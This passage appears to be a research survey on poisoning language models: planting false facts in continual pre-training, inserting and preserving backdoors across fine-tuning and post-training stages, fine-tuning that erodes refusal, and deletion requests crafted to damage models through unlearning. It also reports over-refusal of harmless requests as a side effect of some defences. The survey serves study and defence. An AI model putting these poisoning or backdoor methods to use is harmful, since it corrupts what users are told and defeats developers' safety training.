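Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and on a test of harmless and helpful answers changed little. On a logic test, the 7B model improved from 0.472 to between 0.73 and 0.81, which the researchers attribute to the poison. Before the update, though, the 7B model had scored far below the 3B model's 0.860, so it may have had trouble with the test's format, which the update may have happened to fix.

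The poisoned models also gradually lost the ability to explain their answers. Early in training, they gave fluent reasons for false answers, such as that helium's atomic number is 4 because it has four protons. After more training, the false answers remained but the explanations stopped making sense. When prompted to justify Marseille as the capital of France, a 3B model produced requests for travel tips, apparently in the style of the forum posts it had trained on. Since the training text contained posts like that at every poison ratio, unpoisoned training might have had the same effect.

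Tian and Rizoiu separated the two causes more carefully, using the MMLU benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. After training on false capitals, Qwen3.5-9B-Base scored 4.39 points lower than before, but only 0.31 points lower than the same model trained on true capitals, a difference that could easily be chance. For a false fact about the spleen, the differences were 8.0 and 0.21 points. Nearly all of the general damage was therefore ordinary forgetting, which training on true text would also have caused.

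General benchmarks are thus poor at detecting planted falsehoods. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) found the same with models that learned continually from a stream of true and false claims. It tested a safeguard that rejects updates that damage unrelated knowledge. The safeguard slowed learning but did not filter out the poison, because a lie barely affects facts other than the one it targets.

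A better warning sign is that a model gives a low probability to a claim that contradicts a fact it has learned. The developer can easily check this before training. But true news can get an equally low probability, for example when a country gets a new president, so the developer also needs outside evidence to decide which low-probability claims to accept.

Testing individual facts after the update detects only some of the changes in a model's decisions. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment with 500 false statements per fact, Qwen2.5-0.5B switched from the true capital to the false one on 63 of the game's boards, and 26 of those boards involved facts it still answered correctly. The 1.5B model switched on 18 boards, 12 of which involved facts it still answered correctly.

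### How realistic the update is

The update in *Layer of Truth* contained only passages about the 52 questions, so a poison ratio of 0.5 means that half of the text about these facts was false. An attacker would not have to corrupt half of a normal corpus, and might need only a few hundred false passages to target one fact in an update of billions of words. But those passages would have to outnumber the true statements of that fact, which is nearly impossible for the capital of France and much easier for an obscure drug interaction or the address of a small company. Nightshade benefits from concept sparsity for the same reason.

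The training settings also favour the attacker. Each step used only four passages, all about the chosen facts. In ordinary continual pre-training, a step covers far more text on many subjects, so any one false passage influences the update much less. Churina and colleagues never mixed their poison with ordinary text, so it is hard to say how many more passages the attacker would need in ordinary training.

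Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment was closer to a real update. It used Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, which falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for various fire-related reasons and charged only 24 over allegedly deliberate fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 256,000 tokens, 1.76% of which came from 100 passages containing the false claim. When asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, the model claimed arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts.

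The three runs produced the claim in 5, 2 and 8 of their 12 answers. Ten of the twelve prompts didn't mention arson, so the model usually brought up the story by itself. It also repeated the story without the figure 183, and training text that gave the correct number, 24, but described the arrests misleadingly still led the model to produce the claim. A developer who searched the model's answers for the false number would miss much of the misinformation.

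The false text made up under 2% of a small update, so this attack is much less extreme than the one in *Layer of Truth*. But the model probably had no firm knowledge of the police figures beforehand, so the experiment is better evidence that a small amount of false text can teach a model a new falsehood than that it can overwrite an established fact.

Labeling false text as false may not stop a model from learning it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts by training models on synthetic documents, some of which opened with a statement that they were false. The models still absorbed the claims, and the warnings weakened the effect only for egregious falsehoods. A model could therefore learn a plausible lie during an update even from text that warns against it. The corrected posts in the bushfire experiment did much less harm, perhaps because they replaced the false claim instead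 of repeating it with a warning.

### Why 250 documents are not enough to replace a fact

The best-known figure for how little poison a language model needs is 250 documents, from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents in which ordinary text was followed by a trigger phrase and then by random tokens. With 250 such documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest model needed no more poison than the smallest, although it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of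 its training tokens.

This result applies to a backdoor, whose trigger is a phrase that hardly occurs in ordinary text. No clean document teaches the model to do anything else after the trigger, so more clean data doesn't weaken the backdoor much. When the target is a fact, some of the clean data contradicts the poison, and the amount that does so grows with the corpus. An attack on a fact also has to overcome a behaviour that the model already has, whereas a backdoor adds a new one.

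*Layer of Truth* allows a rough comparison of poison with and without competing true passages. At a ratio of 1.0, the 3B model had been trained on about 90 false passages per question by step 1,161, and the average logit difference was -4.78, in favour of the false answers. At a ratio of 0.1, it had been trained on about the same number of false passages by the end of training, but also on about 780 true ones, and the average was between +3 and +4, in favour of the true answers. If the false passages were spread evenly over the questions, the amount of poison that succeeded on its own mostly failed when true passages greatly outnumbered it.

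Souly and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles continual pre-training. They resumed training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples and hardly on their share of the data. When they continued training on clean text only, the backdoor slowly weakened. Later clean text could be a stronger remedy for an overwritten fact, because some of it would state the truth. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pre-training backdoors survive post-training.

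*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) is a closer comparison for facts and opinions. It poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data, and the resulting changes in the models' beliefs survived post-training. At that rate, poisoning a corpus of a trillion tokens would take a billion tokens. Nobody seems to have established how the number of false documents needed to overwrite a well-known fact grows with corpus size.

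### Getting false text into the training data

Carlini and colleagues earlier put the cost of poisoning some web-scale datasets below 60 dollars. Their attacks exploited known sources. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a listed address that is for sale and change what it shows. Attackers can also edit Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues estimated that they could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, equivalent to about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training corpus, according to Souly and colleagues. That is more than the 0.1% in the experiment on persistent poisoning. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3, so Wikipedia edits may now reach a much smaller share of the data.

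Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined a less selective route, in which automated accounts post comments on many websites. They estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random page from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, would end up in a training corpus. It is the product of three probabilities:

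$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013 .$$

The first is the share of pages with a comment section, the second is the chance that the comment survives text extraction, and the third is the chance that the page passes the language and quality filters. At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus. An attacker who skipped pages without comment sections would need only about 6,300 comments.

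The real number is probably higher. For ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in archived pages instead of posting on live websites. Moderators and spam filters had already let those comments through, but they might have removed the attacker's. The estimate also covers only pages the archive has collected. Advertisements were useless for this purpose because their main content doesn't appear in the extracted text.

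False claims are better suited than gibberish to attacks on continual pre-training, because some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but kept about two thirds of the false or biased claims. A claim that reads like a normal sentence can survive because rewriting is meant to preserve the text's meaning.

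Comments that reach the corpus can shift a model's preferences, at least in small models. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault. The poison made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens. The models became more likely to favour the attacker's choice, but training them to follow instructions removed much of the effect. About 40% of it remained in the smallest model, and less than 15% in the 709-million-parameter model. Since deployed chatbots are far larger and go through much more post-training, the effect on them could be weaker still. A preference between two carmakers is also easier to shift than a fact that the rest of the corpus repeatedly states.

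Proving that anyone has done this to a deployed model is difficult. The most prominent suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites that some researchers believe publish articles partly to influence chatbots. Others dispute that it has had much effect. A chatbot that repeats one of the network's claims may have found the article through a web search, particularly if few reliable sources cover the subject, without any change to its weights. In 2020, Amazon's assistant Alexa gave antisemitic answers drawn from misleading websites, which Tian and Rizoiu classify as a failure in choosing sources, not in training. To distinguish a changed model from a bad search result, researchers would have to question the model with web search turned off and compare it with a version trained before the articles appeared. They would also need access to the training data to show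 which text had caused the change.

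## Fine-tuning data that erodes a language model's safety training

A language model usually learns to refuse dangerous requests late in its training, and further training can undo this, often by accident. When developers fine-tune a model on a narrow task such as maths, it may begin to answer requests it used to refuse, even if the new data contain nothing harmful. An attacker can make the damage worse by adding harmful examples. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) treats both cases as continual learning in which refusal is the earlier task, and tests whether methods designed to prevent catastrophic forgetting can protect it.

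### Refusal as the earlier task

In this setting, a customer uploads data, and a company fine-tunes a model on it and hosts the result. The company chooses the training method but can't be sure what the data contain. Protective training methods depend on the company controlling the training, because anyone who has the weights can train the model without using these methods.

1. The researchers train a model on 10,000 examples of safe behaviour. Half are harmful requests with refusals, and half are harmless requests that sound dangerous.
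2. They fine-tune it on maths problems, on judging whether film reviews are positive, or on writing Python code, with 5,000 to 10,000 examples.
3. In the poisoned runs, harmful requests with harmful answers replace some of these examples, 10% by default.
4. They send the model harmful requests from three test sets, and a separate model judges whether its responses are unsafe.

They also measured how well the model did the new task and how often it refused harmless requests. They compared these methods:

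- *Elastic weight consolidation* and *Learning without Forgetting* store no safety examples. Here the latter keeps the model's internal representations of the customer's data close to those of the safe model.
- *A-GEM* is a cheaper version of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, here with safety examples in its store.
- *Refresh Learning* replays safety examples and adds a small unlearning step before each update.
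- *MagMax* merges models after training. For each parameter, it keeps the change from whichever task changed it more.
- *Dark Experience Replay* (DER) stores safety examples together with the logits that the safe model gave for them.
- *SafeInstr*, *Lisa* and *SafeLoRA* are earlier defences for language models. SafeInstr and Lisa use safety examples during the update, and SafeLoRA restricts how the weights can change.

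The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that LLaMA2-7B complied with after each update. Blank cells mark combinations with no reported figure.

| Method | Maths, clean | Maths, poisoned | Reviews, clean | Reviews, poisoned | Code, clean | Code, poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 66.0 | 76.7 | 6.2 | 78.3 | 46.4 | 86.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | | 1.6 | | 8.7 | |
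| MagMax | 16.0 | | 2.2 | | 9.3 | |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 16.6 | 1.6 | 15.0 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | | 0.2 | | 0.0 | |
| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| SafeInstr | | 5.8 | | 6.4 | | 7.2 |
| Lisa | 0.0 | 1.8 | | 6.6 | | 1.2 |
| SafeLoRA | | 24.4 | | 72.4 | | 35.5 |

The poison's share of the damage depends on the task. Clean maths data raised compliance to 66%, and the poison added only 11 points. Clean film reviews did little harm, so nearly all the damage in the poisoned run came from the poison.

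Models trained with DER complied with few harmful requests and performed well on the new task, though DER was not the safest method in every test. With clean data, it lowered the share of maths problems solved from 24.8% to 22.0%. Refresh Learning was slightly safer but lost eight points of accuracy on film reviews. When Alssum and colleagues repeated the maths test on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, the unprotected models complied with 83.7% and 78.8% of harmful requests, respectively. With DER, they complied with 7.1% and 4.0%. Lisa reduced Gemma's rate to 0.6%, but the model then solved only 21.0% of the maths problems, compared with 32.6% under DER.

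DER's advantage was clearer with more poison. When harmful examples made up 30% of the maths data, LLaMA2-7B complied with 4.8% of harmful requests under DER, 7.1% under Lisa and 59.9% under Learning without Forgetting. Learning without Forgetting seems to fail abruptly, as compliance rose from 2.7% at a poison ratio of 10% to 55.6% at 20%. However, its compliance figures in the main comparison are identical with and without poison on all three tasks. This may be a copying error, in which case the method may start to fail at a lower ratio.

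### Why matching the old outputs works

DER minimises

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{user}}}\big[\text{CE}(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim B}\big[\lVert f_\theta(x)-z\rVert^2\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary error on the customer's data. In the second, $B$ is the store of safety examples, and $z$ and $f_\theta(x)$ are the logits that the safe model and the current model produce for example $x$. Like elastic weight consolidation, this term penalizes change, but in the model's outputs instead of its weights. The weights can change as much as the new task requires, provided that the model still responds to harmful requests as before.

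The company prepares the store before the customer uploads anything, so poisoned uploads can't alter it. Learning without Forgetting has no such store and compares the old and new models on the customer's own data. When that data includes harmful examples, the same text trains the model both to comply and to keep its old representations.

A-GEM does have a clean store, but it uses it only to correct individual steps. If $g_{\text{user}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ are the gradients of the loss on the customer's data and on the stored examples, a training step of size $\eta$ changes the safety loss by about

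$$-\eta\; g_{\text{user}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}} .$$

A negative product means that the step would make the model less safe, so A-GEM removes the part of the step that conflicts. But the formula is only an approximation, and A-GEM has no way to correct small errors once they have added up. DER's penalty, in contrast, grows as the outputs drift. This difference probably explains why poison hurt A-GEM much more, since harmful examples conflict with refusal at nearly every step.

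The store of safety examples can be small. DER used 250 in the maths test, and reducing them to 50 raised compliance only from 2.3% to 3.5%. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also reports that a small set protects well if the developer chooses clear refusals that cover many kinds of harm.

After poisoned updates, models protected with DER refused between 9% and 16% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, while unprotected ones refused about 1%. Alssum and colleagues suggest that replaying safety data makes a model oversensitive. But they don't report the safe model's refusal rate before the update, so DER may have preserved existing caution.

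### What Dark Experience Replay preserves

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, distinguished between using stored safety examples to match the old model's logits, as DER does, and training the model directly on the text of the stored refusals and helpful answers. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three clean tasks in sequence: Python code, summaries of German news and science questions. The table gives averages over three task orders.

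| Model and training | Complies with harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, before the updates | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Mistral, no protection | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Mistral, DER | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Mistral, written answers | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral, both | 7.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama, before the updates | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama, no protection | 38.3% | 11.1% |
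| Llama, DER | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Llama, written answers | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Llama, both | 1.4% | 72.3% |

DER kept each model close to its starting point, including its faults. Mistral complied with about half of the harmful requests both before and after the updates. Llama was safer but refused most of the harmless requests in this difficult test, and DER preserved that too. Alssum and colleagues had just trained their own models to refuse, so DER had good behaviour to preserve.

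Training on written answers can improve an initially unsafe model, but it made Mistral refuse two thirds of the harmless requests. When the researchers combined both methods, changing the store from 70% harmful requests to an even split reduced these refusals by 11 to 15 points but increased compliance with harmful requests by 1 to 6 points. Scores on the three new tasks hardly differed between the methods, so a developer who tested only those tasks would not notice the change in either direction.

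The order of the updates also matters. Science questions raised Llama's compliance to only 10.4% when they came first, but compliance averaged 47.7% when they came last. Testing the safety of each dataset separately could therefore underestimate the damage from a sequence of updates.

### When the old behaviour is a backdoor

In the experiments described so far, the model was clean before the harmful data arrived. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order. An attacker plants a backdoor in a model and publishes the weights, then users unaware of the backdoor download the model and fine-tune it on clean data. The trigger makes the model give a harmless refusal message, so the experiments measure whether the backdoor survives, not whether the model becomes dangerous.

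Simple backdoors mostly faded with further training. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, one backdoor worked on 87% of triggered prompts at first, 4% after training on clean film reviews, and 2% after further training on code and maths. Cui and colleagues therefore designed a backdoor to survive further training. Their approach can be described with the same formula that describes conflict in A-GEM. If the gradients of the backdoor's loss and a legitimate task's loss point in broadly the same direction, training on the task also lowers the backdoor's loss, which strengthens the backdoor.

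They planted such a backdoor in the film-review task of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then trained the model on a round of clean film reviews, and afterwards used three methods to train it on code and maths.

| Update on code and maths | Backdoor works | Accuracy on film reviews | Score on code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All weights, no protection | 67% | 80.8% | 45.8% |
| All weights, with replay of clean reviews | 100% | 87.8% | 46.2% |
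| Some weights frozen | 100% | 95.0% | 9.8% |

Freezing weights and replaying film reviews both protected the backdoor as well as the film-review task. Freezing did so because it left part of the poisoned model unchanged. The replayed reviews contained no triggers, but they maintained the backdoor by keeping the model good at the task to which the attacker had tied it.

This is consistent with the success of DER, because methods that prevent forgetting favour what a model learned before the update over what the update teaches it. They help protect a sound model from a poisoned update, but if the attacker has already poisoned the model, they can also preserve a backdoor that the user's clean data might otherwise have weakened.

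The effect isn't automatic, as the simple backdoor in the Llama model faded even though the code and maths update included replayed film reviews. Cui and colleagues didn't test DER, whose stored safety examples contain no triggers and so would not directly record a backdoor's behaviour. All their models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not apply to larger ones. The experiment still gives developers a reason to inspect a downloaded model before they protect its old behaviour. One detector recognised 99% of the triggered inputs in the Qwen model but also flagged 10% of the clean ones.

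### Poison at successive training stages

An attacker can act before a model is finished, because post-training has several stages, often with data from different suppliers. After supervised fine-tuning, developers commonly train on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one labelled. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on these pairs. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a separate reward model, trained on the pairs, to score the language model's answers.

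*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an attacker poisons more than one post-training stage. The attacker's goal was a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests only when a trigger is present. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in supervised fine-tuning, or about 90 of the 24,500 training examples, made the trigger work more than 90% of the time. Preference training on clean data then brought the success rate close to zero, whichever preference-training method was used.

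Poisoning both stages was more effective than poisoning one. With DPO on a Qwen model of 1.7 billion parameters, poisoning 1.5% of the preference data alone gave a success rate of 92.8%, while poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs gave 100%. Sanderson and colleagues describe this as splitting a fixed budget, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes, so the two attacks don't necessarily use the same number of samples. The interaction between the stages was stronger with PPO. In larger models, poisoning either stage alone had almost no effect, but poisoning both worked. The 1.7-billion-parameter model resisted the combined attack.

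A developer who tests each stage separately could therefore miss an attack that spans both. In these runs, the same attacker used one trigger in both stages. Sanderson and colleagues also tested independent attackers who chose different triggers, and found that their attacks did not reinforce each other. After DPO, the later attacker's trigger lowered the average score that a clean reward model gave to Llama's answers from 1.14 to -5.23, while the earlier attacker's trigger lowered it only to 0.44. Both triggers together had about the same effect as the later one alone. After PPO, neither trigger had much effect. Independent attackers are thus much less dangerous than one attacker with access to two suppliers, and the later stage largely overwrites the earlier attack.

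Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the earlier backdoor without removing it, but their three-stage experiment gives reason to doubt this. When they poisoned supervised fine-tuning, ran clean DPO and then poisoned PPO, the backdoor did not return. The successful two-stage attacks included no clean preference training between the stages, so they show that poisoned training can keep a backdoor active, not that a deactivated one survives clean training. A clean stage between two untrusted ones may be a useful defence.

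### Whether the model has forgotten how to refuse

A model that stops refusing harmful requests may have lost the ability to refuse, or it may still recognise those requests but no longer act on that recognition. The second possibility resembles the spurious forgetting of facts that Zheng and colleagues found.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that the loss of safety is mostly shallow. They trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 ordinary instructions and answers, and its compliance with harmful requests rose from 6% to 75%. When they did the same to versions with extra safety training, 10 safety examples brought compliance back to 0%, and 50 were enough after an update with 5,000 ordinary examples. Without any retraining, starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version, but only from 85.7%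 to 34.9% in another.

Guo and colleagues also used the logit lens to track the scores of words that begin a refusal. After the update, these scores still rose through the layers, but the scores of words that begin a compliant answer rose higher. Replacing the damaged model's final-layer state with the safe model's restored 97% of the difference in scores. This is weak evidence that the damaged model retains the ability because, as in *Layer of Truth*, the restored information comes from the healthy model.

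Other repairs support the same conclusion. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) removes the part of the weight change that looks like random noise, which appears to restore refusal without using safety data. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that three restoration steps made a model's pattern of losses on harmful examples almost identical to the original model's.

Fast recovery could also mean that refusal is easy to learn again. After Guo and colleagues trained all the weights of a Llama model on 5,000 examples, its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 69% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They describe this as catastrophic forgetting. But 50 safety examples were enough to restore refusal in models with this kind of damage. To tell recovery from relearning, researchers would have to give the same examples to a model that never had safety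 training and see whether it learned to refuse more slowly. They should also check that the repaired model still answers harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would also comply with 0% of harmful requests.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado showed that a model can refuse again without using its old mechanism. They located a direction in the network's activations that separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Blocking it removed 69% of refusals in the original Llama model and 71% in the model updated with DER, but only 6% in the model updated with written refusals. The written refusals seem to have taught the model another way to refuse.

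Harmful examples may damage safety training more deeply than ordinary ones. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10 harmful examples and tracked the internal directions associated with refusal. As training continued, the model used these directions less, and the directions moved. The paper interprets this as damage to the structure behind refusal that ordinary catastrophic forgetting alone doesn't adequately explain.

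The training method affects how much general knowledge a model loses along with its refusals. When Guo and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on the 5,000 ordinary examples and left the original weights fixed, compliance rose from 6% to 45%, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 69% to 65%.

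## Deletion requests used to damage a language model

Outsiders may be able to change a model's weights by asking its operator to delete their data, even if the operator never lets customers fine-tune the model. European law often gives people the right to have their data deleted. Retraining the model without the data would be the surest way to remove it, but this takes far too much computation for a large language model. Researchers have therefore developed forms of *unlearning* that need less. These methods update a trained model and are meant to remove chosen data or knowledge from it.

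*Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a service in which the user supplies the text to forget, called the forget set, and the operator chooses the algorithm. This lets an outsider write training data that the operator has promised to use, whereas someone who poisons web pages has to hope that a developer collects them.

### Gradient ascent and its side effects

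The basic method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training. If $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ is a set of text whose knowledge the model should retain, the operator minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\Big[\sum_t \log p(x_t\mid x_{<t},\theta)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\big[L_r(x;\theta)\big].$$

The first term is the usual next-word loss with its sign changed, so training makes each word $x_t$ of the forget set less likely given the words before it. The second term, which pure gradient ascent omits, protects the retained text.

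The first term has no natural stopping point. If $z$ is the logit of the next word and $p$ its probability, the slope of $\log p$ with respect to $z$ is $1-p$. This factor shrinks to zero as the model learns the word in ordinary training, but grows towards 1 as the model forgets it under gradient ascent. Gradient ascent therefore pushes the logit down hardest when the word is already forgotten. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) describes the result as excessive unlearning, which damages the whole model.

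The loss also treats every word alike. In Ren and colleagues' example, "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988", only the title and perhaps the date are worth forgetting. But training also makes "born" less likely after "was" and "Watermelon" less likely after "The author of", a phrase with nothing private in it. The retained text can't fully repair this, because it may not contain the same ordinary words.

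According to research that Ren and colleagues cite, the model often keeps the knowledge but learns to claim ignorance or make something up when a prompt contains words from the forget set. If a user asks about the book's author and the location of the Eiffel Tower in one prompt, the model may fail to answer either question. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) compares this to a backdoor the operator planted by accident, with words from the forget set as the trigger.

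### How the damage adds up

Many deletion requests share wording. Suppose that a phrase such as "lives at" has a probability of 0.9 where it belongs, and that each request containing it lowers its log-odds by 0.5. One request reduces the probability to about 0.85, and ten reduce it to about 0.06. A name that appears in only one of the ten has its log-odds lowered only once, so the requests suppress the shared wording far more than the private details.

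*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared deletions made one after another with the same deletions made separately, each starting from the original model. For a similar degree of forgetting, the sequential deletions damaged the model more, and the gap widened with each request. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, warns that the loss per request is often much greater than 3%. Even at 3%, 20 requests would leave 54% of the original performance.

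### A burst of requests

*FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who exploits this accumulation. The attacker has no access to the weights, but poses as an ordinary user and sends many deletion requests in a short time. Each request forces another update, until the model fails even at tasks unrelated to the requests. The paper compares this to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone overloads a website with traffic.

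Their experiments used 600 invented texts containing personal details, imitation copyrighted material or harmful content such as rumours. They first trained each model on all 600, then sent requests to delete 300 of them one at a time. A second copy of the model, trained without the deleted texts, served as the reference. The utility score is

$$U=\max\left(0,\;1-\left|\frac{R}{R_{\text{ref}}}-1\right|\right),$$

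where $R$ and $R_{\text{ref}}$ measure how well the updated model and the reference know the retained texts. $R$ is the geometric mean of three measures: the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and next-word accuracy. A score of 1 means that the model matches the reference. If any one of the three measures collapses, the whole score falls close to zero, which may exaggerate the damage.

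The first reported scores are for 60 requests. The table also shows the percentage of school maths problems in the GSM8K test that each model solved at the end. Blank cells mark a method that didn't work with the testing software.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, utility after 60 | Utility after 300 | Maths after 300 | Qwen3-14B, utility after 60 | Utility after 300 | Maths after 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
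| Reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 58.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained texts | 0.01 | 0.48 | 47.1 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 69.3 |
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.09 | 50.8 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 57.9 |
| NPO+KL | 0.68 | 0.60 | 53.0 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 73.1 |
| ALKN | 0.80 | 0.62 | 57.1 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 74.7 |
| O³ | 0.90 | 0.63 | | 0.91 | 0.75 | |
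| FIT | 0.88 | 0.71 | 57.0 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 74.3 |

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler alternative to gradient ascent. NPO+KL also penalises changes in the model's predictions on retained text. ALKN comes from *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*. O³ keeps the original weights and puts the changes in small add-on modules. FIT is Xu and colleagues' own method.

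Pure gradient ascent had destroyed Llama-3-8B by the first measurement. Qwen3-14B lasted longer but scored zero by 180 requests. NPO did narrower damage to Llama-3-8B, leaving it with almost no knowledge of the retained texts but still able to solve most of the maths problems it had solved before. That fits *Unlearning’s Blind Spots*, which reports that unlearning particularly harms knowledge similar to what the operator removed. But NPO's damage doesn't always stay narrow, since it left the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B unable to solve any maths problems.

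The utility score in the third row may have recovered from 0.01 to 0.48 because the model relearned the retained texts. That method trains on these texts during every update, and the utility score tests knowledge of them. For such methods, the maths score is a better measure of how much of the original model's ability remains.

### How FIT filters requests and limits updates

FIT processes each request in three stages.

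1. It splits the request into chunks and compares each one with earlier requests. A chunk that closely resembles an earlier one goes no further unless removing it noticeably changes the model's loss on the request. This test is meant to keep "My name is Bob" in the request even if someone has already asked to delete "My name is Alice".
2. It measures how sensitive the model's loss is to small changes in the numbers that represent the request. If sensitivity is low, it trains the model on random labels, which is an aggressive method. It uses NPO for medium sensitivity and NPO+KL for high sensitivity.
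3. It switches off each layer in turn to see how much the loss changes, then updates only the 25% of layers that matter most for the request.

FIT's choice of algorithm contributed most to preserving utility. Without it, utility on Llama-3-8B after 300 requests was 0.07 instead of 0.71, and the maths score fell to 14.1%. Utility was 0.48 when FIT updated every layer and 0.63 when it skipped the filter.

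FIT slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. By 120 requests, its utility on Llama-3-8B had fallen to 0.71, slightly below that of ALKN and O³, but it then held steady while theirs kept falling. On Qwen3-14B, its maths score was still more than ten points below the reference. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) also found that neither ALKN nor O³ maintained both forgetting and utility as requests accumulated. It proposes restricting each update so that it interferes less with earlier deletions.

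Xu and colleagues tested only ordinary requests. They did not write requests to cause harm, try to get around the filter or vary how fast requests arrived. The results show that 300 honest requests can ruin a model under some methods, but they give little evidence of how FIT would cope with an attacker. An attacker who knew about the filter could make each request different enough to pass.

The speed of the burst probably matters less than the threat model implies. If the operator updates the model after every request, 300 requests do much the same damage in an hour as in a year, unless someone repairs the model in between. A burst mainly gives the operator less time to notice the damage.

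### Requests written to cause harm

*A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (2023) had already proposed that a user could alter the data before submitting it for deletion. For example, a request to delete 100 images of one class could carry hidden information about a second class, so that the model forgets the second class too.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, tested how much damage such requests can do to image classifiers. Unlearning methods assume that the forget set comes from the training data, but the operator may not check. Their attacker starts with 10 to 100 real training images and changes the pixels to make the classifier as inaccurate as possible after the deletion. If $U$ is the unlearning algorithm and $f$ the original classifier, the attacker solves

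$$\max_{X}\; L_{\text{retain}}\big(U(f,X)\big).$$

A white-box attacker has the weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the result. A black-box attacker adds random noise to the images, checks whether the loss after deletion rises or falls, and adjusts the images accordingly. The operator used gradient ascent, with or without protection for the retained data. The table gives accuracy on test images after the most damaging attacks.

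| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White-box attack | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Black-box attack | 8.5% | 1.3% |
| Guessing | 10% | 0.1% |

A request with at most 100 images fits into a single training step, so one update was enough to ruin the classifier. The factor $1-p$ from the language-model loss probably helps to explain why. A classifier that gives a training image's correct label a probability of 0.99 barely changes when gradient ascent is applied to that image, because $1-p$ is 0.01. If the attacker alters the image so that the probability falls to 0.2, the factor is 80 times larger, and the attacker can also choose the direction of the change.

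The black-box results rest on the generous assumption that the attacker knows the loss after each trial deletion, which would require the operator to run many deletions and reveal the results. An attacker could instead prepare the images on a surrogate model, but Huang and colleagues found that such images only sometimes worked on other models.

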